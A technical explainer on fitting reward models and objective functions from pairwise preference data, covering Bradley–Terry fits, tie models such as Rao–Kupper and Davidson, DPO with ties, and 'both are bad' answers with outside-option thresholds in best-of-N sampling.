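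A neural reward model learns the measures as well as the weights. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one built from a 72-billion-parameter language model. Its last step is a weighted sum of the language model's internal features, and its training maximises the same Bradley–Terry likelihood as for the routes. The developers got the best results from a single pass through the data. A network that large could fit almost any set of answers, so stopping early probably helps keep the gaps from growing too large.

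Such models need a lot of data, and *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) calls the cost of human comparisons a bottleneck. Returns also diminish quickly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a larger reward model instead of a user. The improvement an optimiser could obtain grew as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, going from a thousand to a million comparisons would increase the improvement by only about 41%.

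People also can't read a neural reward model's priorities from its parameters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if the preferred responses are often detailed or polite, the model may reward those features even where they are irrelevant. In a weighted sum, someone could notice a suspicious weight for length. A weighted sum is the sensible starting point for one user with known measures and a few dozen answers. An AI developer scoring free text has no such list of measures, and so has little choice but to use a neural network.

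### Good predictions with the wrong weights

A function can predict a user's choices correctly and still have the wrong weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves this with a simple case. If one route in every pair is better on all the measures and the user always picks it, any positive weights predict the answers perfectly, so the answers don't show whether punctuality matters more than fuel. A function with the wrong weights would pass a test on more pairs of the same kind, then fail when a solver had to trade one measure against another.

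If the user's answers contain no errors, the number of comparisons needed for good predictions grows only in proportion to the number of measures. But this applies to new pairs from the same source as the old ones, and an optimiser may produce very different solutions.

Errors can make the weights easier to learn. If the user picks the better route only 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a gap of 0.4, which gives information about the weights even when there is no trade-off between the routes. This works only if the formula is right. A real dispatcher who sees that one route is better in every way may pick it almost every time, however small the advantage, and the program would then overestimate the weights.

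Errors make the user's choice harder to predict when two solutions have similar true scores. If the scores differ by 0.04, the user picks the better solution 51% of the time, and it takes roughly 10,000 answers to distinguish that from a coin toss. Ranking such a pair wrongly gives the user a solution whose true score is only 0.04 lower.

Recovering the weights requires training pairs that differ in enough independent ways. Pukdee and colleagues measure this by "connectivity", which is low when the training pairs hardly vary in some respect that matters in the test. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets and tested them all on pairs from one of these, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of pairs correctly. Models trained on two safety-focused data sets ranked only 74% and 75% correctly, although they gave the test responses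 widely separated scores.

### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

Some preferences do not fit a single score. If a dispatcher prefers route A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce the cycle. Pukdee and colleagues proved that with enough data the fit approaches the Bradley–Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the user's. Closest here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the model gives low probability to answers the user often gives, and which gives more weight to pairs that appear more often.

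If the three pairs appear equally often, the closest model gives all three routes the same score. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and each of the other two pairs makes up 10%, the model ranks the routes A, C, B, even though the dispatcher's preferences haven't changed. It then predicts that the dispatcher will choose A over C 54% of the time, when the dispatcher actually prefers C 60% of the time.

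More data cannot remove this kind of error. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the choices followed the Bradley–Terry model and by 6.6 when they did not.

Sometimes only the shape of the curve that converts a score gap into a probability of winning is wrong. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, learns that curve along with the scores and requires only that a larger gap never lowers the chance of winning. This method cannot represent a cycle either, because each item still has one score, and it is no longer guaranteed to find the best fit.

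### How the pairs were produced

AI developers often create training pairs by best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developers pair it with either the worst response or a random one of the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a Bradley–Terry fit learns from such pairs.

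The simplest case pairs the best of N responses with a separate random one. If one response beats a share F of all responses and another beats a share F′, the learned gap between the two is approximately (N − 1)·log(F/F′), provided every individual response is rare. For responses that beat 90% and 45% of the others, the gap is about 0.7 when N = 2 and 10.4 when N = 16. The order is right both times, but the size of the gap depends on N and on the mix of responses, so it does not measure how strongly the judge prefers one to the other.

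When both responses come from the same N, as they usually do, the better one wins every time. The data are then separable, so the scores stay finite only if something other than the data limits them.

A larger N makes the gaps wider and easier to learn, but it leaves few comparisons between middling responses. In simulations, a larger N worked better with few training pairs, while N = 2 did as well or better with 8,192 or more. With real prompts and a reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when human labels are scarce.

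That advice may not suit a user who can only compare two solutions at a time. Finding the best of 16 solutions in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons. The paper states that finding the best of N takes at most log₂ N comparisons, which would be 4 for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds. Producing 2,048 pairs this way would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as asking about 8,192 pairs. A large N saves effort only if the user can pick the best of many solutions at a glance.

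## Learning from ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for the answer that neither solution is better, yet users often give this answer when they can. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that people had judged 29.4% of the pairs in a public set of Chatbot Arena votes to be ties. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave both responses the same score in 17.0% of pairs.

A program can discard ties, count each tie as half a win for each solution, or use a model that gives ties their own probability. The best method depends largely on why the user called a tie.

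### What a tie can mean

| Reason for the tie | Example | Are the true scores close? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Two routes take equally long, use the same fuel and are equally familiar | Yes |
| Difference too small to notice | One route saves a few drops of fuel | Yes |
| No way to compare | One route is far more punctual, the other far cheaper, and the dispatcher cannot weigh one against the other | Unknown |
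| Easy problem | The van has one parcel and all day to deliver it | Yes for this problem, perhaps not for a harder one |
| Avoiding effort | It is late, and "equal" is the quickest answer | Unknown |

Guo and colleagues reproduce an easy problem from Chatbot Arena, in which a user asked for the height of Mount Everest. One system gave it in a single sentence, and the other added where the mountain is, how it got its name and why climbers go there. The user saw no obvious difference. Both responses answered the question, so the comparison is little evidence of which system would do better on a hard one.

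Improving one solution by a noticeable amount and asking again can show whether the user values the two equally or cannot compare them. If a dispatcher valued two routes equally and one now saves an extra litre of fuel, the dispatcher should prefer that route. A dispatcher who could not compare the routes will probably still be unable to.

Unlike other ties, ties given to avoid effort come quickly, become more common late in a session, and turn up even when one solution is better on every measure.

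Most data sets don't record the reason for a tie. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a scale that uses the same middle level for responses that are about equal and for cases where the annotator is unsure.

A program that treats a tie as exact equality, as the first map-making program did, can learn distorted weights. Route A is 0.3 better than route B on punctuality and 0.1 better on driver familiarity, but 0.3 worse on fuel saving. If the dispatcher calls them a tie, such a program requires the fuel weight to equal the punctuality weight plus a third of the familiarity weight. Fuel would then count for more than punctuality, although the dispatcher's true weights are 2 for fuel and 3 for punctuality.

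### Discarding ties or splitting them

AI developers often discard ties. The Llama 3 team, for example, trained only on pairs where the annotator marked one response as better or significantly better, and left out pairs of similar responses.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, defends discarding ties when the aim is to find which of two AI models people prefer. A tie favours neither model, so it doesn't help show which one is preferred.

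Learning an objective function also requires estimating the sizes of its weights, and a tie can be more useful for this than a plain choice. Suppose one route is 0.2 better on punctuality, another is 0.3 better on fuel saving, and they are otherwise the same. If the dispatcher finds them equally good, punctuality must count for about 1.5 times as much as fuel saving. A plain choice would show only that the ratio is probably above 1.5, or probably below it.

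A tie provides less information than an answer that gives the size of the gap between two solutions. In a simulation, *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) had an artificial decision-maker rank alternatives and use cards to show the gaps between them. Alternatives whose true values differed by less than a threshold went on the same level, so the program got no information about the gap between them. As the threshold rose from 0 to 0.10, one measure of ranking quality fell from 0.418 to 0.335 for one fitting method and from 0.354 to 0.285 for another. Both declines are about a fifth, though the paper calls them moderate.

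The simplest way to keep ties is the half-win rule, which counts each tie as half a win for each side and then fits the Bradley–Terry model as usual. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes Chatbot Arena's use of this rule.

In *XFlow* (2026), experts ranked computer-drawn outlines of lesions on chest X-rays. The paper objects that the half-win rule turns one observation into two and discards the fact that the expert could not rank one outline above the other. Giving each half-win half the weight of a plain choice avoids the double counting, but the program still cannot distinguish ten ties from five wins for each side.

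Forcing a user to choose has much the same effect. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that people who see no difference pick at random. Each solution then wins about half of the comparisons that would have been ties, so these comparisons still affect the fit even without a tie button.

### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Two older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties a probability of their own. Both use the strength of a solution, λ = e^score.

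P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published theirs in 1967. It assumes that the user sees the gap in scores with some random error and names a winner only if the gap they see exceeds a threshold. With a parameter θ of at least 1, the threshold is log θ and the probabilities are

P(A) = λ_A / (λ_A + θλ_B)

P(B) = λ_B / (λ_B + θλ_A)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)λ_Aλ_B / [(λ_A + θλ_B)(λ_B + θλ_A)]

When θ is 1 there are no ties, and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

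Roger Davidson's 1970 model has no threshold. It assumes that allowing ties leaves the odds between A and B unchanged, so if A is 1.5 times as strong as B, the user still picks A 1.5 times as often. It also makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths, √(λ_Aλ_B). With a parameter ν of at least 0,

P(A) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

P(B) = λ_B / (λ_A + λ_B + ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

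P(tie) = ν√(λ_Aλ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

Some authors write 2ν where this formula has ν, so a parameter of 1 in their work is a 2 here.

Routes A and B have a gap of 0.4, which makes A about 1.49 times as strong as B. The models then predict these answers:

| | Picks A | Picks B | Tie | A's share of plain choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 60% | 40% | – | 60% |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 43% | 25% | 32% | 63% |
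| Davidson, ν = 1 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 60% |

The two models give similar probabilities, but discarding ties affects the fit differently under each. If the dispatcher follows Davidson's model, the remaining choices still follow Bradley–Terry, and with enough answers the fit gives the correct gap of 0.4. If the dispatcher follows the Rao–Kupper model, which has a threshold, small advantages tend to end in ties. The remaining choices then make the gap look too large, and the fit gives 0.53. The half-win rule makes the gap too small, at 0.36 for the Rao–Kupper dispatcher and 0.27 for the Davidson one.

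Liu and colleagues derived this shrinkage for the Rao–Kupper model. It is at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.22 when θ is 2. When θ is 5, a true gap of 0.4 appears as 0.22. The two solutions stay in the same order, so the error does most harm where the size of the gap matters.

A program can learn θ or ν along with the weights. If there are too few ties for that, one can instead estimate t, the share of equally good pairs that the user would call a tie, and set θ = (1 + t)/(1 − t) or ν = 2t/(1 − t). The values in the table correspond to t = 1/3.

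The choice of model matters less when ties are rare. In *XFlow*, 9.9% of the experts' comparisons were ties. With the fitted parameters, two equally good outlines would tie 11% of the time under Rao–Kupper (parameter 1.241) and 10% under Davidson (parameter 0.232).

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses a related model that works on one feature at a time. A language model compares two items, such as cover letters, and names the features on which they differ. Not mentioning a feature counts as evidence that the items are similar in that respect. Each feature has its own parameter to account for the language model's general tendency not to mention it. The parameters θ and ν play a similar role for a user who often presses "equal".

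### How hard a tie pulls

When a program climbs the log-likelihood, a tie pulls the two scores together. The strength of the pull is the slope of the tie's log-probability with respect to the gap:

| Current gap | Half-win rule | Davidson, ν = 1 | Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

When two solutions' scores differ by 2, a tie pulls the scores together more strongly under the half-win rule than under Davidson's model, because Davidson's model allows for some ties even between unequal solutions. The pull is strongest under the Rao–Kupper model, where a tie is evidence both that A's lead did not reach the threshold and that B's did not, and each limits the gap from one side.

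The three methods also differ over a series of answers. Suppose two users each compare the same pair ten times. One picks A six times and B four times, while the other picks A twice and calls eight ties. Keeping θ at 2 and ν at 1, the estimated gaps are:

| Treatment | 6 for A, 4 for B | 2 for A, 8 ties |
|---|---|---|
| Discard ties | 0.41 | Infinite |
| Half-win rule | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Davidson | 0.61 | 0.61 |
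| Rao–Kupper | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Discarding the ties leaves the second user with two wins out of two, which causes the same problem as the separable data described earlier. For a fixed ν, Davidson's estimate depends only on wins plus half the ties, so it is the same for both users. Rao–Kupper gives the second user a smaller gap, which seems right for someone who saw no difference eight times out of ten.

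Data that include ties can also be separable, meaning that some set of scores and thresholds puts every answer in the correct range. Afsharrad and colleagues proved that such data have no best finite fit, so they add a penalty on the thresholds.

### Training language models with ties

Two studies from 2024 applied these models to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by dividing its probability under the model being trained by its probability under the original model, then multiplying the logarithm of that ratio by a constant. It puts the difference between two responses' scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model to make the recorded choices more probable.

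Liu and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper model but had no ties labelled by people. Instead, they had two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, label the equally good responses in a public data set of more than 160,000 pairs. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553, so the ties reflect the judge's standard as well as the responses.

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of ties and plain choices. The larger the share of ties, the more often its responses beat those from ordinary DPO. This comparison is rather easy to win when the share of ties is high, because ordinary DPO was then learning from choices between responses that the judge considered equal.

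Liu and colleagues also tried correcting the shrinkage in data where annotators had been forced to choose. With the correction, a very small language model ranked 60.4% of test choices correctly, up from 53.3%. For the larger model, the corrected version won 55.8% of decisive verdicts with Llama as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen.

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) constructed ties from machine translations. A language model wrote 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence, and an automatic measure scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a pair with a clear winner, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They made similar data from French sentences and from summaries of online posts.

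Ordinary DPO performed worse when tied pairs were added to its training data as if they were clear preferences. Adding the ties did not hurt performance when DPO used the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model. These versions performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, and the trained models stayed closer to the original model.

The benefit was larger when the models had to recognise ties. Chen and colleagues tested them on new translations, half of them clear pairs and half ties:

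| Training | Clear pairs identified | Ties identified | Spread of score gaps on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| Ordinary DPO, ties as plain choices | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, with ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The spread is a standard deviation. A gap of 13 means near certainty under Bradley–Terry, so the model trained only on clear pairs was often extremely confident about two translations of almost equal quality. An optimiser would select solutions based on such gaps. These ties were constructed from translations of similar quality, but a real user's ties may have any of the other causes.

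Guo and colleagues later tested a Rao–Kupper version of DPO on people's votes from Chatbot Arena. The table shows the percentage of test choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Training data | Ordinary DPO | Rao–Kupper version |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, no ties | 77.47 | 76.80 |
| Arena, 17% ties | 76.33 | 78.47 |
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.40 | 77.20 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.00 | 76.40 |

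When the training data contain ties, the model that allows for them does better on both datasets. It is less clear whether the training data should include ties. The best result with Arena ties is only one percentage point above ordinary DPO without them, which would be a difference of 15 pairs if the test set had 1,500, as UltraFeedback's did. On UltraFeedback, the Rao–Kupper version did better without ties.

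The UltraFeedback training sets all had 20,000 pairs, so each tie replaced a plain choice. Guo and colleagues trained two language models on these sets. As the share of ties rose from 0 to 30%, one model's conversation score fell steadily from 6.74 to 6.24 on a ten-point scale. The other model did best with 20% ties. A user's ties are usually extra answers, since discarding them doesn't produce new plain choices, and the experiment is weaker evidence about that case.

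The threshold did not need fine tuning, because accuracy hardly changed between 0.1 and 0.5. However, training failed in some runs at 0.8 and above.

### More than three answers

The Rao–Kupper model extends easily to answers such as "slightly better" and "much better". Each answer corresponds to a range of gaps, with the tie in the middle. The second map-making study also used ranges, with limits set by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues learn the limits from the data and let each answer occur with some probability even when the gap lies outside its range.

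They trained reward models on two sets of human judgements, both on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" through equal to "significantly better". They compared their method with three older ones that adjust the Bradley–Terry loss by a hand-picked amount for each level. Their preferred version, which has the same limits for both sides, beat all three in three of six comparisons on one benchmark and four of six on another.

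It predicted people's answers much better than the older reward models did. On 448 new pairs, it came within one level of the human answer 72.5% of the time, compared with at most 48.7% for the older models when limits were fitted to their scores afterwards.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two scores was 0.501, against 3.827 for plain Bradley–Terry. Some of this difference may be due to scale, because a Bradley–Terry model can stretch all its scores without changing their order, while the penalty on the thresholds discourages this in their model. The number of errors, which does not depend on scale, fell from 433 to 282.

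None of these comparisons tests the effect of ties alone, so they support graded answers in general more than ties in particular. Experiments in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) test ties more directly and suggest that including some tied pairs in the training data helps a reward model learn. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the levels in the score rather than in the user's answer, by giving each response a probability for every rating on a scale. This allows ties, because two responses can receive the same rating, but the method learns from choices of one response over the other.

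### When ignoring ties works better

The strongest evidence for discarding ties comes from public leaderboards. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied about 160,000 votes from three arenas, for text, web search and images. Between 30 and 40% of the votes were draws. The study tested four rating systems, including Elo, the chess system, and an updating form of Bradley–Terry. Each system went through the votes in order, predicting the outcome of each vote before using it to update the two models' ratings.

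When the systems skipped the updates for draws, their accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.0% on average in relative terms. Bradley–Terry's accuracy on the search data, for example, went from 46.28% to 47.29%. Accuracy was still measured on all outcomes, including draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference, so the gain did not come simply from making fewer updates.

To learn when draws occur, Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate the questions in 3,000 votes for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. The difference between the two models' ratings had little effect, with draws only 4 to 11% less likely even among the tenth of votes where it was largest.

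Counting such draws as half a win for each model distorts the ratings. Suppose every pair of models draws on a third of the questions because they are so easy, and model A beats model B 73% of the time on the rest, which corresponds to a rating gap of 1. Counting draws as half-wins gives A 65% of the points and a gap of only 0.64, while discarding them gives the correct gap.

Lee's analysis, by contrast, links ties to closeness, since ties were concentrated among pairs of models with small winning margins. The two results may be compatible. Lee's margins average out differences between questions across all the votes on a pair of models, while Tang and colleagues looked at individual votes, where those differences matter most.

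Closeness does not fully explain ties. Ameli and colleagues fitted the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models to Arena votes with a single tie parameter, and the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the parameter vary between pairs of models reduced these errors by two orders of magnitude. Millions of votes are enough to fit the extra parameters, but fifty answers from a single user are enough to fit one tie parameter at most.

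### From leaderboards to one user

A leaderboard gives each AI model one rating for all questions. If two models tie on a question about the height of Mount Everest, the tie is evidence about that question, but moving their ratings closer together because of it affects the predictions for every other question.

An objective function scores solutions rather than systems. If a user finds two answers about Mount Everest equally good, the answers should have equal scores for that question, even if very different systems wrote them. A tie should therefore pull their scores together, so the arena result is not a reason to discard one user's ties between solutions to the same problem.

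The arena problem can still occur when the same weights are used every day. On a day with a single parcel, the dispatcher may call a tie between routes with punctuality of 0.8 and 0.5 because either is good enough. The program would then lower the punctuality weight, which also applies on days when the schedule is tight. Discarding the tie would help, but a better solution would be to add a measure of how tight the schedule is and let the punctuality weight depend on it.

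### When to model, down-weight or discard a tie

Rao–Kupper is a sensible default for modelling ties when there is one user and one kind of problem. Its threshold represents the most common reason for a tie, a difference too small to matter or notice, and the model adds only one parameter. It fits best if ties become rarer as the predicted gap between the two solutions grows, which a program can check by sorting the answers by that gap. If ties remain fairly common at larger gaps, Davidson's model is an alternative, because under it a tie pulls the two solutions' estimated values together less strongly.

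If some ties probably come from haste or an inability to compare, the program should give them less weight. One way is to assume that the user calls a tie for unrelated reasons in a small share ε of comparisons:

P(tie) = ε + (1 − ε) × P(tie under Rao–Kupper)

With ε at 10% and θ at 2, the pull of a tie falls from 0.72 to 0.42 at a gap of 2, and from 0.98 to 0.08 at a gap of 5. A tie keeps most of its pull when the function gives the two solutions similar scores, but little when the gap is large. Ties at large gaps are still worth checking, because the function's estimate of the gap may be wrong.

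It is better to discard a tie when it does not reflect how the two scores compare. Examples are answers given too quickly to have involved a comparison, pairs the user says they cannot compare, and draws on easy questions in a ranking of AI models. Discarding a tie is also safer than recording it as a choice of one solution over the other, which harmed ordinary DPO in Chen's experiments.

If the reason for the ties is unclear, one can fit the function with and without them and compare how well each version predicts held-out answers in which the user chose one solution. With only a few dozen answers, the difference will often be too small to be conclusive, and asking a follow-up question after each tie ("too close to call, or hard to compare?") would probably be more useful.

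## Learning from "both are bad" answers

A dispatcher who rejects both routes places them below the acceptability threshold without ranking them. With enough of these answers, a program can locate that threshold, which is the zero point on the scale of scores, and detect when even the best available route falls below it.

### Storing rejections as ties, or deleting them

Many systems discard the difference between "both are bad" and "both are good". The first map-making program stored "equally bad" and "equally good" as the same answer. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) similarly treats two AI models as tied on a test question whether both answer correctly or both answer wrongly.

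*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA data set for training reward models, from which the team deleted "both are bad" answers. Annotators compared two AI responses on a six-grade scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or chose "Neither response is valid". The guidelines reserved that last label for pairs so bad that looking for a winner was pointless. Annotators had no "equally good" option, because the team wanted them to look harder for small differences. Three to five people judged each pair, so a pair could stay in the data even if one of them had rejected it.

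Wang and colleagues probably lost little by deleting the "both are bad" answers, because they wanted a ranking and the annotators had also rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. A program that has only comparisons has no such ratings to use instead.

### The outside-option model

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, borrow a model that economists use for choices between products. It treats "neither of these" as a third alternative, called the outside option. In the model, the user's impression of each alternative equals its score plus a random error, and the user picks the one that makes the best impression. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the probability of picking an alternative is its e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all alternatives. With only two alternatives,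 this is the Bradley–Terry model.

If the outside option has a score of c, the probability of picking A is

P(A) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B) + e^c)

Adding a constant to all three scores still changes nothing, so we can subtract c from each of them. The outside option then has a score of 0, and since e^0 = 1,

P(A) = e^s(A) / (1 + e^s(A) + e^s(B))

P(B) = e^s(B) / (1 + e^s(A) + e^s(B))

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + e^s(A) + e^s(B))

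A solution's score now measures how far the solution lies above the threshold, and is negative if the solution lies below it. Dividing the first formula by the third and taking the logarithm gives s(A) = log P(A) − log P(both bad). The answers therefore determine the score itself, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model they determine only the difference between two scores.

Routes A and B have true scores of 3.5 and 3.1. Suppose one dispatcher's threshold is 3.1 and another's is 5.1. Measured from the threshold, the routes score 0.4 and 0 for the first dispatcher, and −1.6 and −2 for the second.

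| Threshold | Score of A | Score of B | Picks A | Picks B | Both are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| 5.1 | −1.6 | −2 | 15% | 10% | 75% |

The odds of choosing A over B are 1.49 to 1 in both rows, so we cannot distinguish the dispatchers from their choices between A and B alone. With a "both are bad" button, ten answers would usually be enough to distinguish them.

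The table also shows the drawbacks of the simpler treatments. Deleting the rejections gives the correct gap of 0.4 for both dispatchers but no threshold. Counting each rejection as half a win for each solution shrinks the gap to 0.28 for the first dispatcher and 0.10 for the second. The worse the solutions are, the more this rule understates the difference between them.

To fit the model, a program estimates the threshold c along with the weights, using the score w·m − c. When the objective is a weighted sum, any local maximum of the log-likelihood is still a global maximum. Each rejection pushes both scores down, because the gradient of its log-likelihood with respect to each score is minus the probability that the model gave to picking that solution. That probability is 0.43 for A and 0.29 for B for the first dispatcher, but only 0.15 and 0.10 for the second, because the model already gave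 rejection a high probability. Without regularisation, the predicted number of rejections at the best fit equals the actual number.

Estimating the threshold precisely takes a fair number of answers. Even if the weights were known exactly, 50 comparisons like the first dispatcher's would leave a standard error of about 0.31 on the threshold, which is most of the gap between the two routes. If the user rejects every pair, or none, no finite threshold fits best, so the program needs a prior or a penalty, as it does for separable data.

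### A fixed bar

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a simpler rule for Chatbot Arena votes, in which the voter rejects both responses when the better one falls below the voter's threshold. Only the voter's impressions of the two responses vary. The threshold is fixed, whereas in the outside-option model it has its own random error.

Suppose both solutions lie at the threshold, so the user would accept each half the time if it were shown alone. Under the fixed bar, the user rejects both only when both impressions fall short, which happens 25% of the time if their errors are independent. Under the outside-option model, rejecting both is one of three equally attractive alternatives, so the user chooses it 33% of the time.

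With Gumbel errors and the bar placed so that a solution scoring 0 passes half the time, the fixed-bar rule gives

P(both bad) = 2^−(e^s(A) + e^s(B))

This comes to 18% for the first dispatcher and 79% for the second, compared with 29% and 75% before. Rejection depends more sharply on quality with the fixed bar, but a few dozen answers would rarely be enough to tell which rule a user follows.

The shape of the errors matters more if the program deletes rejections. The remaining choices still give the right odds if the errors are Gumbel, but may not if they are normal. For example, suppose A scores −1.6, B scores −2, the bar is at 0 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The user finds A better 61% of the time overall, but 71% of the time when at least one solution clears the bar. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to only those choices would estimate the gap between the scores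 at 0.90, twice what it would estimate if the user had to choose every time.

### Adding ties

A user with four possible answers needs a model with four probabilities. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, published one for Chatbot Arena, where voters can pick either response, "Tie" or "Tie (both bad)". They call it the grounded Rao–Kupper model, and it includes an imaginary "bad" competitor with a score of 0. Writing λ for e^score and θ for the tie parameter, as in the ordinary Rao–Kupper model,

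P(A) = λ_A / (λ_A + θλ_B + 1)

P(B) = λ_B / (λ_B + θλ_A + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + λ_A + λ_B)

and a tie has the remaining probability. When θ is 1, this is the outside-option model.

The same story about impressions produces these formulas. If the outside option makes the best impression, the user rejects both solutions. Otherwise the size of the lead decides between a winner and a tie, as in the ordinary Rao–Kupper model. A tie therefore means that at least one of the two seemed good enough. With θ = 2, the model predicts:

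| Scores of A and B | Picks A | Picks B | Tie | Both are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 and 2 | 41% | 24% | 29% | 5% |
| 0.4 and 0 | 33% | 20% | 18% | 29% |
| −1.6 and −2 | 14% | 9% | 3% | 75% |

Ties almost disappear when both solutions are poor, because a user who sees nothing to choose between two bad solutions rejects them.

Frick and colleagues used up to 1.5 million votes to train language models to predict how each of 130 AI models would score on a given question. They then sent each new question to the model with the highest predicted score. The best version of this system scored 1389 on the Arena, against 1364 for the strongest single model it could choose from. The test did not measure the effect of the "both bad" votes separately.

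Davidson's tie model can include "both are bad" as a fourth answer. For example, A, B, a tie and "both are bad" can have weights λ_A, λ_B, ν√(λ_Aλ_B) and 1, with each answer's probability equal to its weight divided by the total. With ν = 1, the first dispatcher picks A 32% of the time and B 21%, calls a tie 26% of the time and rejects both 21% of the time. The odds of A over B stay at 1.49 however bad the routes are. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) keeps the same property when extending Davidson's model to more than two items. But in the four-answer model, the ratio of ties to choices of A or B also stays the same, so the model suits a user who still calls ties between two poor solutions.

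### A test with simulated rejections

Rho and Lee tested whether a reward model with a meaningful zero point can stop a system from returning the least bad of many bad responses. They considered a system that uses best-of-N sampling, where the reward model is used to choose among N candidate responses to each prompt.

The researchers trained a small language model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, to write positive film reviews. They then had it write two continuations for each of 12,000 openings from negative reviews. A separate sentiment-detection program scored each continuation from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), with 0 dividing unacceptable from acceptable.

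The researchers simulated all the answers, including the rejections. For each comparison, they added Gumbel noise to the two sentiment scores and to the outside option's score of 0, then recorded the highest of the three as the answer. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these comparisons.

The answers came from exactly the model that the researchers then fitted, which makes the test easier, but the noise makes it harder because it is large compared with a scale that only runs from −1 to 1. With the model's standard Gumbel noise, a pair of continuations that both score −1 is rejected only 58% of the time, and a pair that both score 1 is rejected 16% of the time.

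The main outcome was the number of false acceptances, cases where the reward model gave the winning candidate a positive score although its true score was negative. False acceptances rose from 104 with one candidate per prompt to 210 with 32. The winners' average true score also rose, so a developer who watched only the average would have seen steady improvement.

Their explanation is that on hard prompts, the language model seldom writes anything acceptable, so nearly every extra candidate is also bad. A bad candidate may win because the reward model overestimates it, and a large overestimate is more likely when there are more candidates.

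Their remedy is to generate the candidates in batches and raise the threshold as the number of candidates grows. On hard prompts, the best of N candidates should be no more likely to exceed the raised threshold than a single candidate is to exceed 0. For instance, if 98% of single responses to such prompts score below 0, the threshold for 16 candidates is the score that 99.87% of single responses fall below, since 0.9987 to the power of 16 is about 0.98. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.599 after 16 candidates and 0.748 after 32. If no candidate exceeded it, the system could return nothing.

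| Method | False acceptances | Acceptable responses held back |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 210 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16, raised bar | 63 | 548 |
| Two batches of 16, bar at 0 | 225 | 73 |

The raised bar cut false acceptances by 70%, and the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. But the system also held back 474 more acceptable responses in order to avoid 147 bad ones. That may be a good bargain for a medical chatbot that can pass the question to a person, and a poor one for a tool that suggests film reviews. (The paper gives the number of test prompts as 1,000, but the counts for each method add up to 2,000.)

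With the bar left at 0, the system stopped as soon as the first batch contained something that seemed acceptable. The average time fell by about 23%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but false acceptances rose slightly.
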